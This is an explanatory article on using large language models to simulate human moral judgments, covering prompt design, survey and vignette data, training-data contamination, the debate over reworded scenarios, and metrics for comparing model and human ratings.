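# Simulating human moral judgment with large language models: prompts, fidelity to survey data, and known biases

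## What it means to simulate moral judgment with a language model

Simulating moral judgment with a large language model means giving the model a moral question and treating its answer as an estimate of how people would answer. A researcher might describe an employee who lies to protect a colleague, ask the model to rate the lie on a scale from very immoral to very moral, and compare the rating with the average from a survey. The researcher can also ask the model to reason according to a particular ethical theory or to answer as a 40-year-old woman from Germany would. Psychologists, opinion researchers and AI developers all run such studies, for different purposes.

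A simulated respondent is a language model that a researcher prompts to answer a survey question as a person or a sample of people would. The verdict is the final answer, such as yes, no or a number on a scale. The rationale is the explanation given with the verdict, which may not reflect how the model reached it. Fidelity is how closely the simulated answers match those of the people being simulated, on a specified measure. Because models change quickly, a fidelity score applies only to a particular model at a particular date.

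### From prompt to answer

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, and repeats this until the answer is complete. The starting text is called the prompt. If the prompt ends with a yes-or-no moral question, the model might assign 90% to "Yes" and 10% to "No" at the token that gives the answer.

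Temperature controls how the software picks each token from the model's probabilities. At temperature 1 it draws in proportion to them, so if "Yes" has a probability of 0.9, about nine runs in ten come out "Yes". At any other temperature T above zero, it first raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. Odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1 at temperature 2 and 81 to 1 at temperature 0.5. At zero the software always takes the most likely token. Real systems depart slightly from this description. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, put 100 moral scenarios three times each to five models, some at temperature zero and some at the provider's default. Depending on the model and its settings, the yes-or-no verdict changed between repeats on zero to seven of the scenarios.

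The 90/10 split between "yes" and "no" describes the probabilities of the model's next word. If 10% of people also said no, that would be either a coincidence or because training produced the match. Yet a common method, repeated sampling, relies on this match. Researchers ask the model the same question hundreds of times and treat the varying answers as if they came from a population.

Most chat models accept a system prompt, which holds standing instructions, and a user message, which holds the question. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) used the system prompt to tell the model that it was answering as a person of a certain age and gender from Germany, a member of the public and "not an expert in ethics, law, or psychology". The user message contained a workplace story and the rating items.

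Post-training is the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned to continue ordinary text. The developer typically rewards answers that people or other models rate as helpful and harmless. A chat model's moral answers therefore reflect the developer's choices as well as the human writing it first learned from.

### Own verdict, prediction and imitation

Take the best-known case in the field, the trolley switch. A runaway trolley is heading for five people who cannot get off the track. A bystander can pull a lever that sends it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. After that description, a prompt could end in any of these ways:

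- Is it morally acceptable for the bystander to pull the lever? Answer yes or no.
- Out of 100 adults in the United States, how many would say that pulling the lever is morally acceptable?
- You are a 67-year-old retired nurse from rural Ohio who goes to church every week. Is it morally acceptable for the bystander to pull the lever? Answer yes or no.

The opening question asks for the model's own verdict, but only in the sense that the prompt names nobody else. The question about 100 adults asks the model to predict the average human answer, which for a yes-or-no item is the share of people who say yes. The prompt about the nurse is a persona prompt, which asks the model to imitate a particular person.

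What counts as a mistake depends on what the model was asked. Suppose that 80 of 100 Americans would say yes. A prediction of 55 is then wrong by 25 points. The model's own verdict of "no" differs from the majority's, but it is not an error about Americans, because the question did not mention them. Researchers can score the nurse's answer only if they have a real respondent who fits her description or many personas whose answers they can add up.

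Imitating individuals and imitating a population are also separate aims, and improving one can worsen the other. Suppose 80 of 100 people answer yes to a question. A simulation that answers yes for everyone agrees with 80 of them but contains no dissenters. One that assigns 20 noes at random reproduces the overall split but agrees with only 68 individuals on average (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), a study based on the US General Social Survey, found that prompt changes that improved the match with individuals could worsen the fit to the overall distribution.

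To simulate a population, researchers can sample a model repeatedly, ask it directly how the answers would be distributed (a distributional prompt), or create many personas. Wu and Dreher report in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) that they used a separate request for each simulated respondent and continued until each condition had 200 usable respondents. In one version of the experiment, they drew the personas' ages from a bell curve centred on about 34 and made 77.6% of the personas women and 30.4% students, in line with an earlier study of real people.

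Published work often mixes the tasks of giving a model's own verdict, predicting people's average answer, and answering as a particular person. Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) used all three in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*. On a set of short moral scenarios, they compared a model's own rating with the human average, which treated the model's verdict as a prediction. On an international survey of family values, they asked models to estimate the average answer in each country. They also had one model answer as individual participants, given their sex, age, country, education, employment, religion and place of residence. All three tasks provide evidence about how well models capture human judgment, but a good score on one does not mean a model will do well on the others.

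*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that the wording of the task matters. The experiment gave six models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Haiku, scenarios in which someone witnesses a crime. The offender ranged from a stranger to a close relative of the witness, and the crime from minor to critical. The prompts then asked "Is it right to report it in that situation?", "Do people report it in that situation?" or "Do you report it in that situation?" When asked what was right or what they would do themselves, the models chose reporting more than 90% of the time on average. When asked what people do, they chose reporting about 50% of the time, and less often as the relationship grew closer. In one example, o3-mini answered that reporting a best friend's burglary is right but that people do not do it.

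People can sincerely judge that they ought to report a friend and then fail to, so a model isn't necessarily wrong when its answers about what is right differ from its answers about what people do. The human check was small and compared somewhat different things. Four annotators marked whether the witness *should* report in 80 scenarios, and the researchers compared those marks with the models' predictions of what people *do*. The contrast between the models' own answers doesn't depend on this check. The researchers also compared differently post-trained versions of OLMo, an openly released model, and found that the gap between "should" and "would" depended on the post-training and on the model's size. They took this as a hint that post-training pushes models towards what ought to happen.

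### Ethical theories and the two trolley cases

Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem in 1967, and Judith Jarvis Thomson gave it its name and much of its later form. The switch case is usually paired with the footbridge case, in which a bystander stands on a bridge over the track next to a heavy stranger and can stop the trolley only by pushing him into its path. Both cases involve killing one person to save five, but most people who accept pulling the lever reject pushing the stranger. Moral philosophers have long used the two cases to distinguish between theories, and researchers now test language models with them.

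Utilitarians hold that only well-being matters in itself and that the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being. A utilitarian pulls the lever and, if the facts are as stated, pushes the man. Some utilitarians assess general rules instead of single acts, and may refuse the push because a rule that allowed it would do harm. Deontology puts rules, duties and constraints first. Many deontologists allow the lever because they see the death on the side track as a side effect, but forbid the push because it uses a man as a tool. Stricter deontologists refuse both, and Thomson herself came to think that the bystander may not turn the trolley.

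Virtue ethicists judge an act by whether a person of good character would do it. This gives no formula, but they tend to accept pulling the lever, with regret, and to see the push as callous. Care ethicists start from relationships and the needs of particular people who depend on each other. They tend to oppose the push and have less to say about the lever when all six people are strangers, though much would change if the person on the side track were the bystander's daughter. Contractualists hold that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. The man on the bridge has a strong reason to reject any principle that lets others use his body to stop a trolley. Contractualists usually permit pulling the lever, but they disagree about how five people's complaints can outweigh one person's when each complaint is weighed individually.

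A "yes" in the switch case tells us little about the theory behind it, since nearly every theory can lead to that answer. The footbridge case separates utilitarians from most of the others. Madur also asked each model to label its answers with one of these five theories or "other". Utilitarian and deontological labels together made up at least three quarters of the total in every model family. A theory prompt is an instruction to judge by one or more such theories.

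According to moral foundations theory, which comes from psychology, a small set of basic concerns shapes people's moral intuitions across cultures. The five usually listed are care versus harm, fairness versus cheating, loyalty versus betrayal, authority versus subversion, and sanctity versus degradation. The theory describes these intuitions but doesn't determine the right choice in a dilemma such as the trolley problem. Researchers use it to make sure that their scenarios cover more than harm, or to classify the words in a rationale. In the whistleblowing experiment, words about loyalty made up a larger share when the models predicted what people do than when they judged what is right.

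### Describing judgments and saying what is right

A survey can test whether most people would pull the lever in the trolley problem, but not whether pulling it is right. Philosophers call the first kind of inquiry descriptive ethics and the second normative ethics. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers evaluate moral reasoning in AI, classifies tests of whether models reproduce the distribution of human moral opinion as descriptive. A simulation that reproduced a population's moral opinions perfectly would also reproduce its prejudices.

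Historically, the distinction has been easy to state but hard to maintain once a system gives answers to the public.

### From crowd labels to simulated participants

Early work tried to predict labels that people agreed on. In *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) released ETHICS, a benchmark of more than 130,000 examples about justice, duties, virtues, well-being and everyday morality. They deliberately left out real dilemmas. Workers in the United States, Canada and Great Britain wrote most of the scenarios, other workers relabelled them, and the researchers discarded those with low agreement. For longer stories, they used Reddit posts with at least 100 votes and at least 95% agreement. The best model at the time, ALBERT-xxlarge, averaged 71.0% on the ordinary test and 47.9% on a harder one. In a side test on about 1,000 contested posts, no model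 was good at telling disputed cases from clear ones, which is necessary for simulating a divided public.

The same paper contains an early trolley result. The researchers had trained another model, RoBERTa-large, to score how pleasant a situation is for the person in it. The model gave −4.6 to pulling a lever that kills one person instead of three and −7.9 to leaving the lever alone. The researchers described this as in keeping with utilitarianism, although the scores measured pleasantness rather than moral judgment.

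*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) introduced Delphi, a model trained on 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments, some of them from ETHICS. Delphi matched the crowd's label on 92.8% of unseen examples, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3. It judged "killing a bear to save a child" okay and "killing a bear to please a child" wrong. Its public demo drew more than four million queries. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, visitors soon got Delphi to produce racist and sexist statements, and a disclaimer appeared on the website within days.

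Delphi's makers called it descriptive. In reply, *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) argued that a system that gives moral judgments inevitably creates and reinforces norms, whatever its designers intend. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) went further, arguing that ethics cannot be benchmarked and that researchers should instead talk about values and specify whose they mean. Both objections are strong against a website that answers "it's wrong" without naming a population. They are much weaker against a forecast of a named population's judgments, which can be checked against survey data. Delphi's makers have moved partway toward such a forecast. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), Jiang, Hwang and colleagues describe the system as predicting the judgments of US participants and note that the labels came mainly from educated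 white crowdworkers.

By 2023, general chat models could answer moral questions without special training. That year, *Can AI language models replace human participants?*, by Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, reported that GPT-3.5's ratings closely tracked average human ratings and proposed using models at certain stages of psychological research. Centaur, a Llama 3.1 model trained on some 10 million human responses from 160 experiments, followed in 2025. Its developers presented it as able to simulate behaviour in any experiment that can be expressed in words. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) offers counterexamples to that claim, and researchers still disagree about replacing participants with models.

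Psychologists want to pilot studies on language models so they can try out rough hypotheses and catch confusing questions before paying for human answers. Opinion researchers want to forecast how the public, or a part of it, would respond, and at least one company already sells "synthetic" participants. These users need a model to predict or imitate human judgments, and its own verdict helps them only to the extent that it matches what people think.

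People now take moral advice from models and let them act, so developers and ethicists who want to check a model's values need its own verdict. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar warn that tests of these values have relied too heavily on whether models match human judgments, and may miss the moral reasoning that advising and acting require.

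## Choosing the scenarios and the human answers to compare with

A fidelity score depends as much on the human answers used for comparison as on the model. Researchers can choose from several kinds of human answers, and a good match with one kind is weak evidence of a good match with another.

### Kinds of human data

Psychologists mostly use rated vignettes. A vignette describes an act in a sentence or a short paragraph, and participants rate it on a scale, say from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). The researcher can change one detail and see how much the ratings change, which is hard to do with other kinds of data. Ratings also show how strongly people feel and how much they disagree. The samples are usually modest, though, and often come from paid online panels. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes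 a typical design, in which 940 people rated 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations.

The Moral Machine was a website that showed visitors a self-driving car about to crash and had them choose who would die. It collected about 40 million decisions. The site varied the characters at random, so researchers can estimate how much each trait counts, such as how strongly people favour the young over the old. *The moral machine experiment on large language models* gave chatbots similar dilemmas. The data are useful for studying trade-offs between lives, but not for measuring how wrong people think an act is. Visitors had to pick an option even if they found both equally bad. The sample is also unrepresentative despite its size, because visitors chose to take part.

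To make claims about what people in a country think, researchers need a survey that randomly samples the whole population. The International Social Survey Programme (ISSP), a network of national research teams that ask the same questions in many countries, requires such samples, with at least 1,000 adults per country. Dillion and colleagues took 38 questions from its 2022 survey on family and gender roles, which covers 32 countries. Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models*, reviewed 45 moral datasets and favour surveys of this type, partly because they record who answered and often come in professional translations. They warn that people may give more respectable answers to an interviewer than to an anonymous web form. ISSP's questions also concern general attitudes, such as whether mothers should work, and have fixed wording, so they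 don't show how a judgment would change if one fact in a story changed.

Crowd labels are cheaper. Paid workers mark thousands of short statements as acceptable or wrong, as they did for ETHICS and for Delphi's training data. Researchers usually merge these marks into one label per item and often drop disputed items, so a model can score well by matching uncontroversial norms without being able to predict where people disagree. Clausen and colleagues note that crowdworkers are often young, liberal and North American, and that ETHICS has no demographic information about its annotators. They recommend calling a match with such labels "agreement" instead of "accuracy", since the crowd's opinion isn't a moral truth.

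Researchers can also compare models with votes from websites such as the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole, where people describe their own quarrels and strangers vote on who is in the wrong. The stories are long and as messy as real life, and anonymity may make voters franker. But posters tell only their own side. Clausen and colleagues also describe Reddit's users as mostly young men in North America, so the votes are poor evidence about the population of any country, though good evidence about the forum.

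These sources also overlap. Clausen and colleagues report that 27 of the 45 datasets share material with one another, and that most of those derive from three: ETHICS, the Reddit-based Scruples, and Social-Chem-101, a collection of everyday rules written by crowdworkers. A model that does well on four benchmarks from this family may therefore have been tested on much the same material each time. Some datasets also contain labels produced by a language model, and those labels can't serve as human data.

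### When the model has already seen the test

Developers train models on large parts of the public web, which includes many published scenarios and questionnaires and sometimes people's answers to them. Researchers call this overlap between training data and test material contamination. A model trained on a scenario and its average rating can repeat that rating even if it cannot judge a new case.

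*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), which compared how people and models revise their opinions after reading online comments, argues that contamination should push models towards agreement with people. Contamination therefore can't explain why a model disagrees with people, but a model that agrees with them may be recalling its training data.

In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much 21 models had memorized of four standard questionnaires, including the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. In one test, they hid the most informative word of each item and had the model fill it in. The models succeeded 39% of the time on average, and GPT-5 succeeded 79% of the time. When given a target score, GPT-5 could also choose answers that missed it by an average of 0.10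 points. The moral questionnaire showed weaker signs of contamination than the ones on personality and general values.

Some of this is guessing rather than memory, since a fluent reader can fill in many missing words. When Han and colleagues gave models only a questionnaire's name and an item's number, the average model's reconstruction was no closer to the real item than a plain definition of the trait (similarity of 0.31 against 0.32). GPT-5 reached 0.56, which is harder to explain by guessing.

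Another check is to reword the questions. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) examined a multiple-choice knowledge benchmark and found 22.2% of its "moral disputes" questions on the web. After the questions were reworded, accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points on ethics and 2.1 points on history. These questions have official right answers, so the drop may differ in size for opinion ratings.

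The usual remedy is to test on human data released after the model's training cutoff, the date its developer stopped collecting text. Dillion and colleagues did this with the ISSP survey, testing GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B on a data file released on 22 August 2025. The file came out after both models' cutoffs, so it could not have been in their training data.

The models could have read much about the survey's contents. GESIS's *Family and Changing Gender Roles*, a page from the German archive that distributes the data, lists earlier rounds in 1988, 1994, 2002 and 2012, with some questions repeated from round to round. The questionnaire for the 2022 round, ISSP's *Family and Changing Gender Roles V* (2021), dates from August 2021 and marks which questions are old. ISSP had also released a partial data file for 22 countries before the final version, and FORS (2023), the Swiss survey centre,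 published documentation for the Swiss part in March 2023. So a model's training data might include both a question and the same country's answers to it from ten years earlier. For countries that took part in both rounds, a sensible control is to use the 2012 averages as the prediction and see whether the model does any better.

Cutoffs have other weaknesses. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025), a guide to collecting word ratings from models, points out that outsiders can't necessarily verify the date a developer gives. Developers may also train later models on the combined file of all five rounds that ISSP (2026) has since released, and a cutoff would then no longer protect against the model having seen the answers. A model with web search can look up the answers whatever its cutoff, so researchers have to turn search off.

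*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) sets a stricter standard for researchers who want to rule out contamination. They must train their own model, use one with open training data, or study only settings that they can verify came after the model's training cutoff. OLMo's developers publish its training text, so anyone can search it for a scenario. Researchers who want to use the strongest commercial models are left with only the third option.

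Researchers can also write new items that match the old ones. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, did this for judgments about whether someone broke a rule. A published vignette described a restaurant with the sign "No Dogs Permitted" and a blind man who enters with his guide dog. The new version had the sign "Dogs are forbidden" and a disabled man with a service dog. The researchers collected answers from 115 people and from GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro and Llama 3.2 90B, and finished by January 2025. All four models had training cutoffs of May 2024 or earlier.

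Both the wording and the purpose of the rule affected people's and models' judgments in the old and new vignettes. People gave the wording slightly less weight in the new set, which nobody had predicted, and all four models shifted in the same direction. Recall of published answers can't explain the models' shift. However, the new vignettes are similar to the old ones, and breaking a rule isn't the same as acting immorally. The experiment shows that models can handle reworded vignettes when the situation stays much the same.

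### Thirty scenarios with a few words changed

*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, by Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), reports the reverse test, in which the wording stays nearly the same but the meaning changes. The researchers took 30 of the 464 scenarios on which GPT-3.5 had closely matched human ratings in 2023 and changed a few words in each, sometimes only a single letter. After exclusions, 374 people in the United States rated either the original or the changed versions from −4 to +4. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Centaur rated both versions, ten times each.

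The researchers expected the models to fail because language models learn from sequences of tokens. They argue that a model can therefore be expected to answer sensibly when text resembles its training data, but may not when similar wording has a different meaning.

People's average ratings for the old and new versions correlated at only .54, compared with .99 for GPT-4o-mini. The average human rating changed by 2.20 points between versions, and GPT-4o-mini's changed by 0.42. Llama's and Centaur's ratings changed more than GPT-4o-mini's, by 1.18 and 1.25 points, but often on different items from people's. Agreement between people and models fell from at least .97 on the old items to between .46 and .64 on the new ones.

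| Change to the scenario | People, old → new | GPT-4o-mini, old → new |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to release *wrongfully* → *rightfully* convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Paying off debts before buying *things for themselves* → *food for their children* | 2.56 → −0.32 | 3.70 → 3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill *stray cats* → *rats* | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to *shame* → *shave* him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
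| Rescuing *a kitten from a tree* → *a tree from a kitten* | 3.05 → 0.80 | 3.78 → 3.61 |
| Closing the lift door before an elderly *neighbour* → *mosquito* gets in | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |

People and models were both told in the instructions that some behaviours might seem bizarre but were "not errors." This makes it less likely that the models took the odd words for typing errors and silently corrected them.

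High agreement on the old items proves little, because every old item has a published human average either below −1.9 or above 2.3. A rater who only labeled each of the 30 items good or bad would correlate with the human averages at .99. If that rater reused the same labels for the new versions without reading them, the correlation would be .52, close to GPT-4o-mini's .53.

### The reply, and how far it holds

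Dillion and colleagues reply that many of the new items are poor questions. If people can't tell what "rescued a tree from an injured kitten" means, their average rating is a poor standard for judging a model. So they wrote 72 coherent rewrites of their own, changing the help or harm done, the vulnerability of the person affected, or the intention behind the act. A sample of 727 people, representative of the United States by age, gender and ethnicity, rated these and 72 originals.

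Judgments from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B correlated with people's at .89 to .95 on the rewrites, compared with .97 to .98 on the originals. Their average error was 0.08 points larger on the rewrites, a difference that could be due to chance. Both studies tested GPT-4o-mini, which scored .53 on Schröder and colleagues' new items and .94 on the rewrites, so the choice of items (and perhaps the prompt, which also differed) has a large effect.

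Dillion and colleagues then had people rate how confusing each scenario was. Schröder and colleagues' new items averaged 2.70, and their own rewrites 1.58. They also measured how much larger the models' errors were on Schröder and colleagues' new items than on the old ones, and whether confusion could account for it:

| What the analysis controls for | Extra error on the new items | 95% confidence interval |
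|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.08 | 0.69 to 1.47 |
| Confusion | 0.63 | 0.06 to 1.20 |
| Confusion and the variability of human ratings | 0.44 | −0.21 to 1.08 |

With both controls, the extra error is no longer statistically significant, and Dillion and colleagues conclude that confusing items probably explain much of the poor performance.

Part of this is persuasive. Recent models do seem to follow people's judgments of ordinary new scenarios, including ones unlikely to be in their training data. The fall in correlation on Schröder and colleagues' items also looks worse than it is. The human averages for the new items bunch towards the middle of the scale, which lowers the correlation even if the errors stay the same size.

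The statistical argument is weaker. "Not significant" here means that 30 pairs of items are too few to tell whether there is any extra error. The last interval runs from no extra error to 1.08 points, the whole of the original gap. Nearly all the information about confusion also comes from pairs that became more confusing, so the estimate for an equally clear pair depends on extending a straight line to the edge of the data.

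Dillion and colleagues acknowledge a problem with controlling for variability in the ratings. Ratings can vary because an item is badly written, which makes the average an unreliable target, but they can also vary because people disagree. If models do worse on questions that divide people, controlling for variability hides that failure while reducing the noise.

The item about prisoners has the most varied human ratings of all 30 rewrites, with a standard deviation of 2.93, even though "rightfully convicted" is clear English. An adjustment for variability therefore discounts the model's error more on this item than on any other. Sampling noise can't explain the error. If about half of the 374 participants rated the new version, the standard error of their average is roughly 2.93/√187, or 0.21 points, and GPT-4o-mini was more than 5 points away. The model also gave 3.81 to someone who pays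 off debts before buying food for their children, an act that people rated slightly below neutral, and that sentence should be easy for anyone to read.

Even silly items matter if the goal is to predict what people will say. People rated the scenario with the elderly mosquito 1.22 on average, and a good simulation would have come close to that. GPT-4o-mini rated it −3.28, as if the scenario still involved the neighbour. A researcher who plans to ask only sensible questions can reasonably care less about such errors.

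The findings of a smaller study with coherent edits fall between the two camps. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, took dilemmas about breaking a moral rule and added a reason to break it by spelling out the benefits, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or turning a stranger into a relative. They compared 22 models with 132 people on 20 of the scenarios.

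Nearly all the models shifted towards breaking the rule, as people did, but most models responded most to the explicit benefits. Those benefits had the smallest effect on people, raising rule-breaking by 8.3 percentage points, while the family tie had the largest, at 12.2 points. Agreement with people on the unedited dilemmas also did not reliably predict whether a model would shift on the same items as they did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched people's verdict category on half of the unedited dilemmas, but its shifts for family ties correlated with theirs at only .09. Correlations across 20 scenarios are very rough, and GPT-4o wrote the edits, so the study is better evidence that the problem exists than of its size.

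Together, the experiments support using recent models on clear, everyday scenarios, including new ones, but a model's answers may not register a one-word change that reverses the moral point. The four models Schröder and colleagues tested are old by now, and a current one may well judge the prisoners example correctly, but researchers have to check for this problem in their own scenarios.

### Rules for choosing items

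- Choose the human data to fit the claim. A statement about a country needs a random sample of its people, and a statement about what makes an act worse needs vignettes that differ in one respect.
- Write some new items, collect the human answers after the model's cutoff, and keep both offline until testing ends. For borrowed items, trace the dataset back to its source and record when the questions and the answers each became public.
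- Make two variants of each scenario. One should keep the meaning and change the words, as Nunes and colleagues did, and the other should change the meaning with as few words as possible. A model that relies on surface wording will tend to move on the first and stay put on the second.
- Include mild, neutral and disputed cases. Report what score a rater would get by sorting the items into good and bad, so that readers can see what the model adds.
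- Have people rate the clarity of every item, and drop the confusing ones before looking at any model's moral ratings. A model can help with a first pass, since GPT-5's guesses about which scenarios would confuse people correlated with their actual ratings at .81. It shouldn't be the model under test, because that could favour items the model happens to handle well.
- Keep clear items that divide people, and report the model's errors on them separately instead of adjusting them away.
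- Give people and models the same wording, scale and instructions, including any warning about strange content.

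## Measuring how close simulated answers are to human ones

Researchers need a formula to score how closely simulated answers match human answers to the same scenarios. Depending on the formula, the same answers can look nearly perfect or poor. The usual measures compare only verdicts, as do most of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed, so they don't show whether the reasons match.

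### Average ratings

Write hᵢ for people's average rating of scenario i, mᵢ for the model's rating, h̄ and m̄ for the averages of these over all scenarios, and n for the number of scenarios. The most common measure is Pearson's correlation:

r = Σ(mᵢ − m̄)(hᵢ − h̄) / √[Σ(mᵢ − m̄)² × Σ(hᵢ − h̄)²]

The correlation coefficient r runs from −1 to 1, and it equals 1 when the model's ratings, plotted against people's, fall on any rising straight line. It stays the same if the model rates every act two points too high or makes every judgment twice as strong.

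Two other measures use the gaps themselves:

Mean absolute error = Σ|mᵢ − hᵢ| / n

Mean squared error = Σ(mᵢ − hᵢ)² / n

Mean absolute error is the average size of the gap between simulated and human answers, in scale points. Mean squared error gives more weight to large gaps, so one gap of 2 points counts as much as four gaps of 1 point. Its square root is in scale points again.

Suppose people rate five acts −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 on a scale from −4 to +4, and a model rates them −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. The correlation is 1, but the ratings differ by 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2 points, so the mean absolute error is 6/5, or 1.2, and the mean squared error is 10/5, or 2. The average signed error is zero because the model rates good acts too high and bad acts too low by equal amounts.

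An error of 1.2 doesn't reveal what went wrong. The model could have the acts in the wrong order, or in the right order on a stretched scale. An identity separates the possibilities, with sₘ and sₕ as the standard deviations of the model's and people's ratings across scenarios:

Mean squared error = (m̄ − h̄)² + (sₘ − sₕ)² + 2sₘsₕ(1 − r)

The term (m̄ − h̄)² is above zero if the model's ratings are too high or too low on average. The term (sₘ − sₕ)² grows as the model's ratings become more or less spread out than the human ones. Only the last term depends on the correlation. In the example, the whole error of 2 comes from (sₘ − sₕ)².

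As the reworded items showed, correlation also depends on how widely the scenarios range. If a model's answers differ from the human averages by random errors with a standard deviation of 0.8, r is about sₕ/√(sₕ² + 0.8²), where sₕ is the standard deviation of the human averages. With errors of the same size, r is therefore .95 for a set that runs from cruelty to heroism (sₕ = 2.5) but .78 for a set of milder acts (sₕ = 1).

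Error measures have the opposite weakness, because they depend on the length of the scale. On the ISSP family survey, GPT-4.1's estimates of country averages correlated with the real ones at only .60, yet Dillion and colleagues report a mean squared error of 0.43. All four models in their test on moral scenarios had larger errors but much higher correlations. Many ISSP questions have five answer options, while the scenarios used a nine-point scale. Shrinking a nine-point scale to five points divides every squared error by four.

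### Yes-or-no verdicts

For verdicts, researchers often report majority match, the share of scenarios where the model gives the majority's answer. This measure doesn't account for the size of the majority, so if 51% of people say yes, a "yes" counts as fully right and a "no" as fully wrong. A model can also score well without distinguishing between scenarios. If most people condemn the act in 90 of 100 scenarios, a model that condemns everything scores 90%.

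Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if the model's verdicts were shuffled at random among the acts. For the model that condemns everything, pₑ is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, which equals pₒ, so kappa is zero. Suppose a second model condemns 90 acts, as the majority does, and agrees with the majority on 85 of the 90 acts the majority condemns and 5 of the 10 it approves. This model also matches the majority 90% of the time, but its pₑ is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so its kappa is 0.44.

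Kappa computed on majority labels still treats a 51% majority like a 99% one. Because the agreement expected by chance (pₑ) depends on the mix of scenarios, kappas from different datasets are hard to compare.

### The whole spread of answers

Averages and majorities leave out disagreement. To compare full distributions, write pⱼ for the share of people who choose answer j and qⱼ for the model's share. Total variation distance is the share of answers that would have to move for one distribution to become the other:

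Total variation distance = ½ Σ|pⱼ − qⱼ|

Earth mover's distance also counts how far they have to move. On a scale with equal steps, it is the sum of the gaps between the running totals Pⱼ and Qⱼ:

Earth mover's distance = Σ|Pⱼ − Qⱼ|

If 10, 20, 40, 20 and 10% of people choose the successive answers on a five-point scale, and a model always picks the middle one, the two averages are equal, so comparing averages gives the model a perfect score. But the total variation distance is ½(0.1 + 0.2 + 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 0.6. The earth mover's distance is the sum of the gaps between the running totals, which are 0.1, 0.3, 0.7, 0.9 and 1 for people and 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1 for the model, so it is 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.8.

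Total variation distance does not depend on the order of the answers. It is 0.1 whether a model moves the 10% of answers at "strongly agree" to "agree" or to "strongly disagree". The earth mover's distance is 0.1 in the first case and 0.4 in the second, but it treats all steps on the scale as equally large and has no meaning for answers without an order.

KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler, comes from information theory:

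KL(q relative to p) = Σ qⱼ ln(qⱼ/pⱼ)

Suppose 73% of people say yes to a question and a model always says yes. The divergence of the model relative to people is 1 × ln(1/0.73), or 0.31. The divergence of people relative to the model is infinite, because its formula contains 0.27 × ln(0.27/0). Which one to use depends on the purpose. The first is large when the model gives answers that people rarely give, and the second is large when the model leaves out answers that people give.

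Some researchers avoid an infinite divergence by replacing zero probabilities with a tiny number, but the result then depends on the number they choose. If this model's chance of answering "no" is set to 0.1%, the divergence of people's answers relative to the model's is 1.28. If it is set to one in a million, the divergence is 3.15.

Jensen-Shannon distance solves this by comparing each distribution with a, the average of the two:

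Jensen-Shannon distance = √[½ KL(p relative to a) + ½ KL(q relative to a)]

The Jensen-Shannon distance is always finite and is the same in both directions, but it ignores the order of the answers. For the model that always picks the middle of the five-point scale, the distance is 0.52 with natural logarithms and 0.63 with base-2 logarithms, so a paper has to state the base. Some papers leave out the square root and call the result a divergence.

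These measures can rank methods differently. Dillion and colleagues compared two ways of getting a distribution from Qwen3 32B on the same 81 scenarios. Compared with repeated sampling, asking for the share of people at each rating gave a slightly smaller total variation distance (by 0.07) and Jensen-Shannon distance (by 0.06) from the human answers, but a clearly larger earth mover's distance (by 0.83). It put fewer answers at the wrong rating, but those answers were much farther off.

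### High correlations and large gaps

In 2023, Dillion and colleagues started the debate by reporting that ratings from text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5, correlated at .95 with people's average ratings of 464 scenarios. The scenarios came from five published papers and described acts ranging from shouting at a waiter to pulling someone out of the way of a car. The researchers gave the model 16 other scenarios as examples before it rated the 464. An older language model had reached .79 on a cruder task with only two answers, immoral or not.

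In one of the five datasets, the correlation was above .93 for every gender and age group. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a single set of ratings will correlate highly with both men's and women's answers if the two groups mostly agree about which acts are worse. In that case, the model could get high correlations without reproducing any differences between them.

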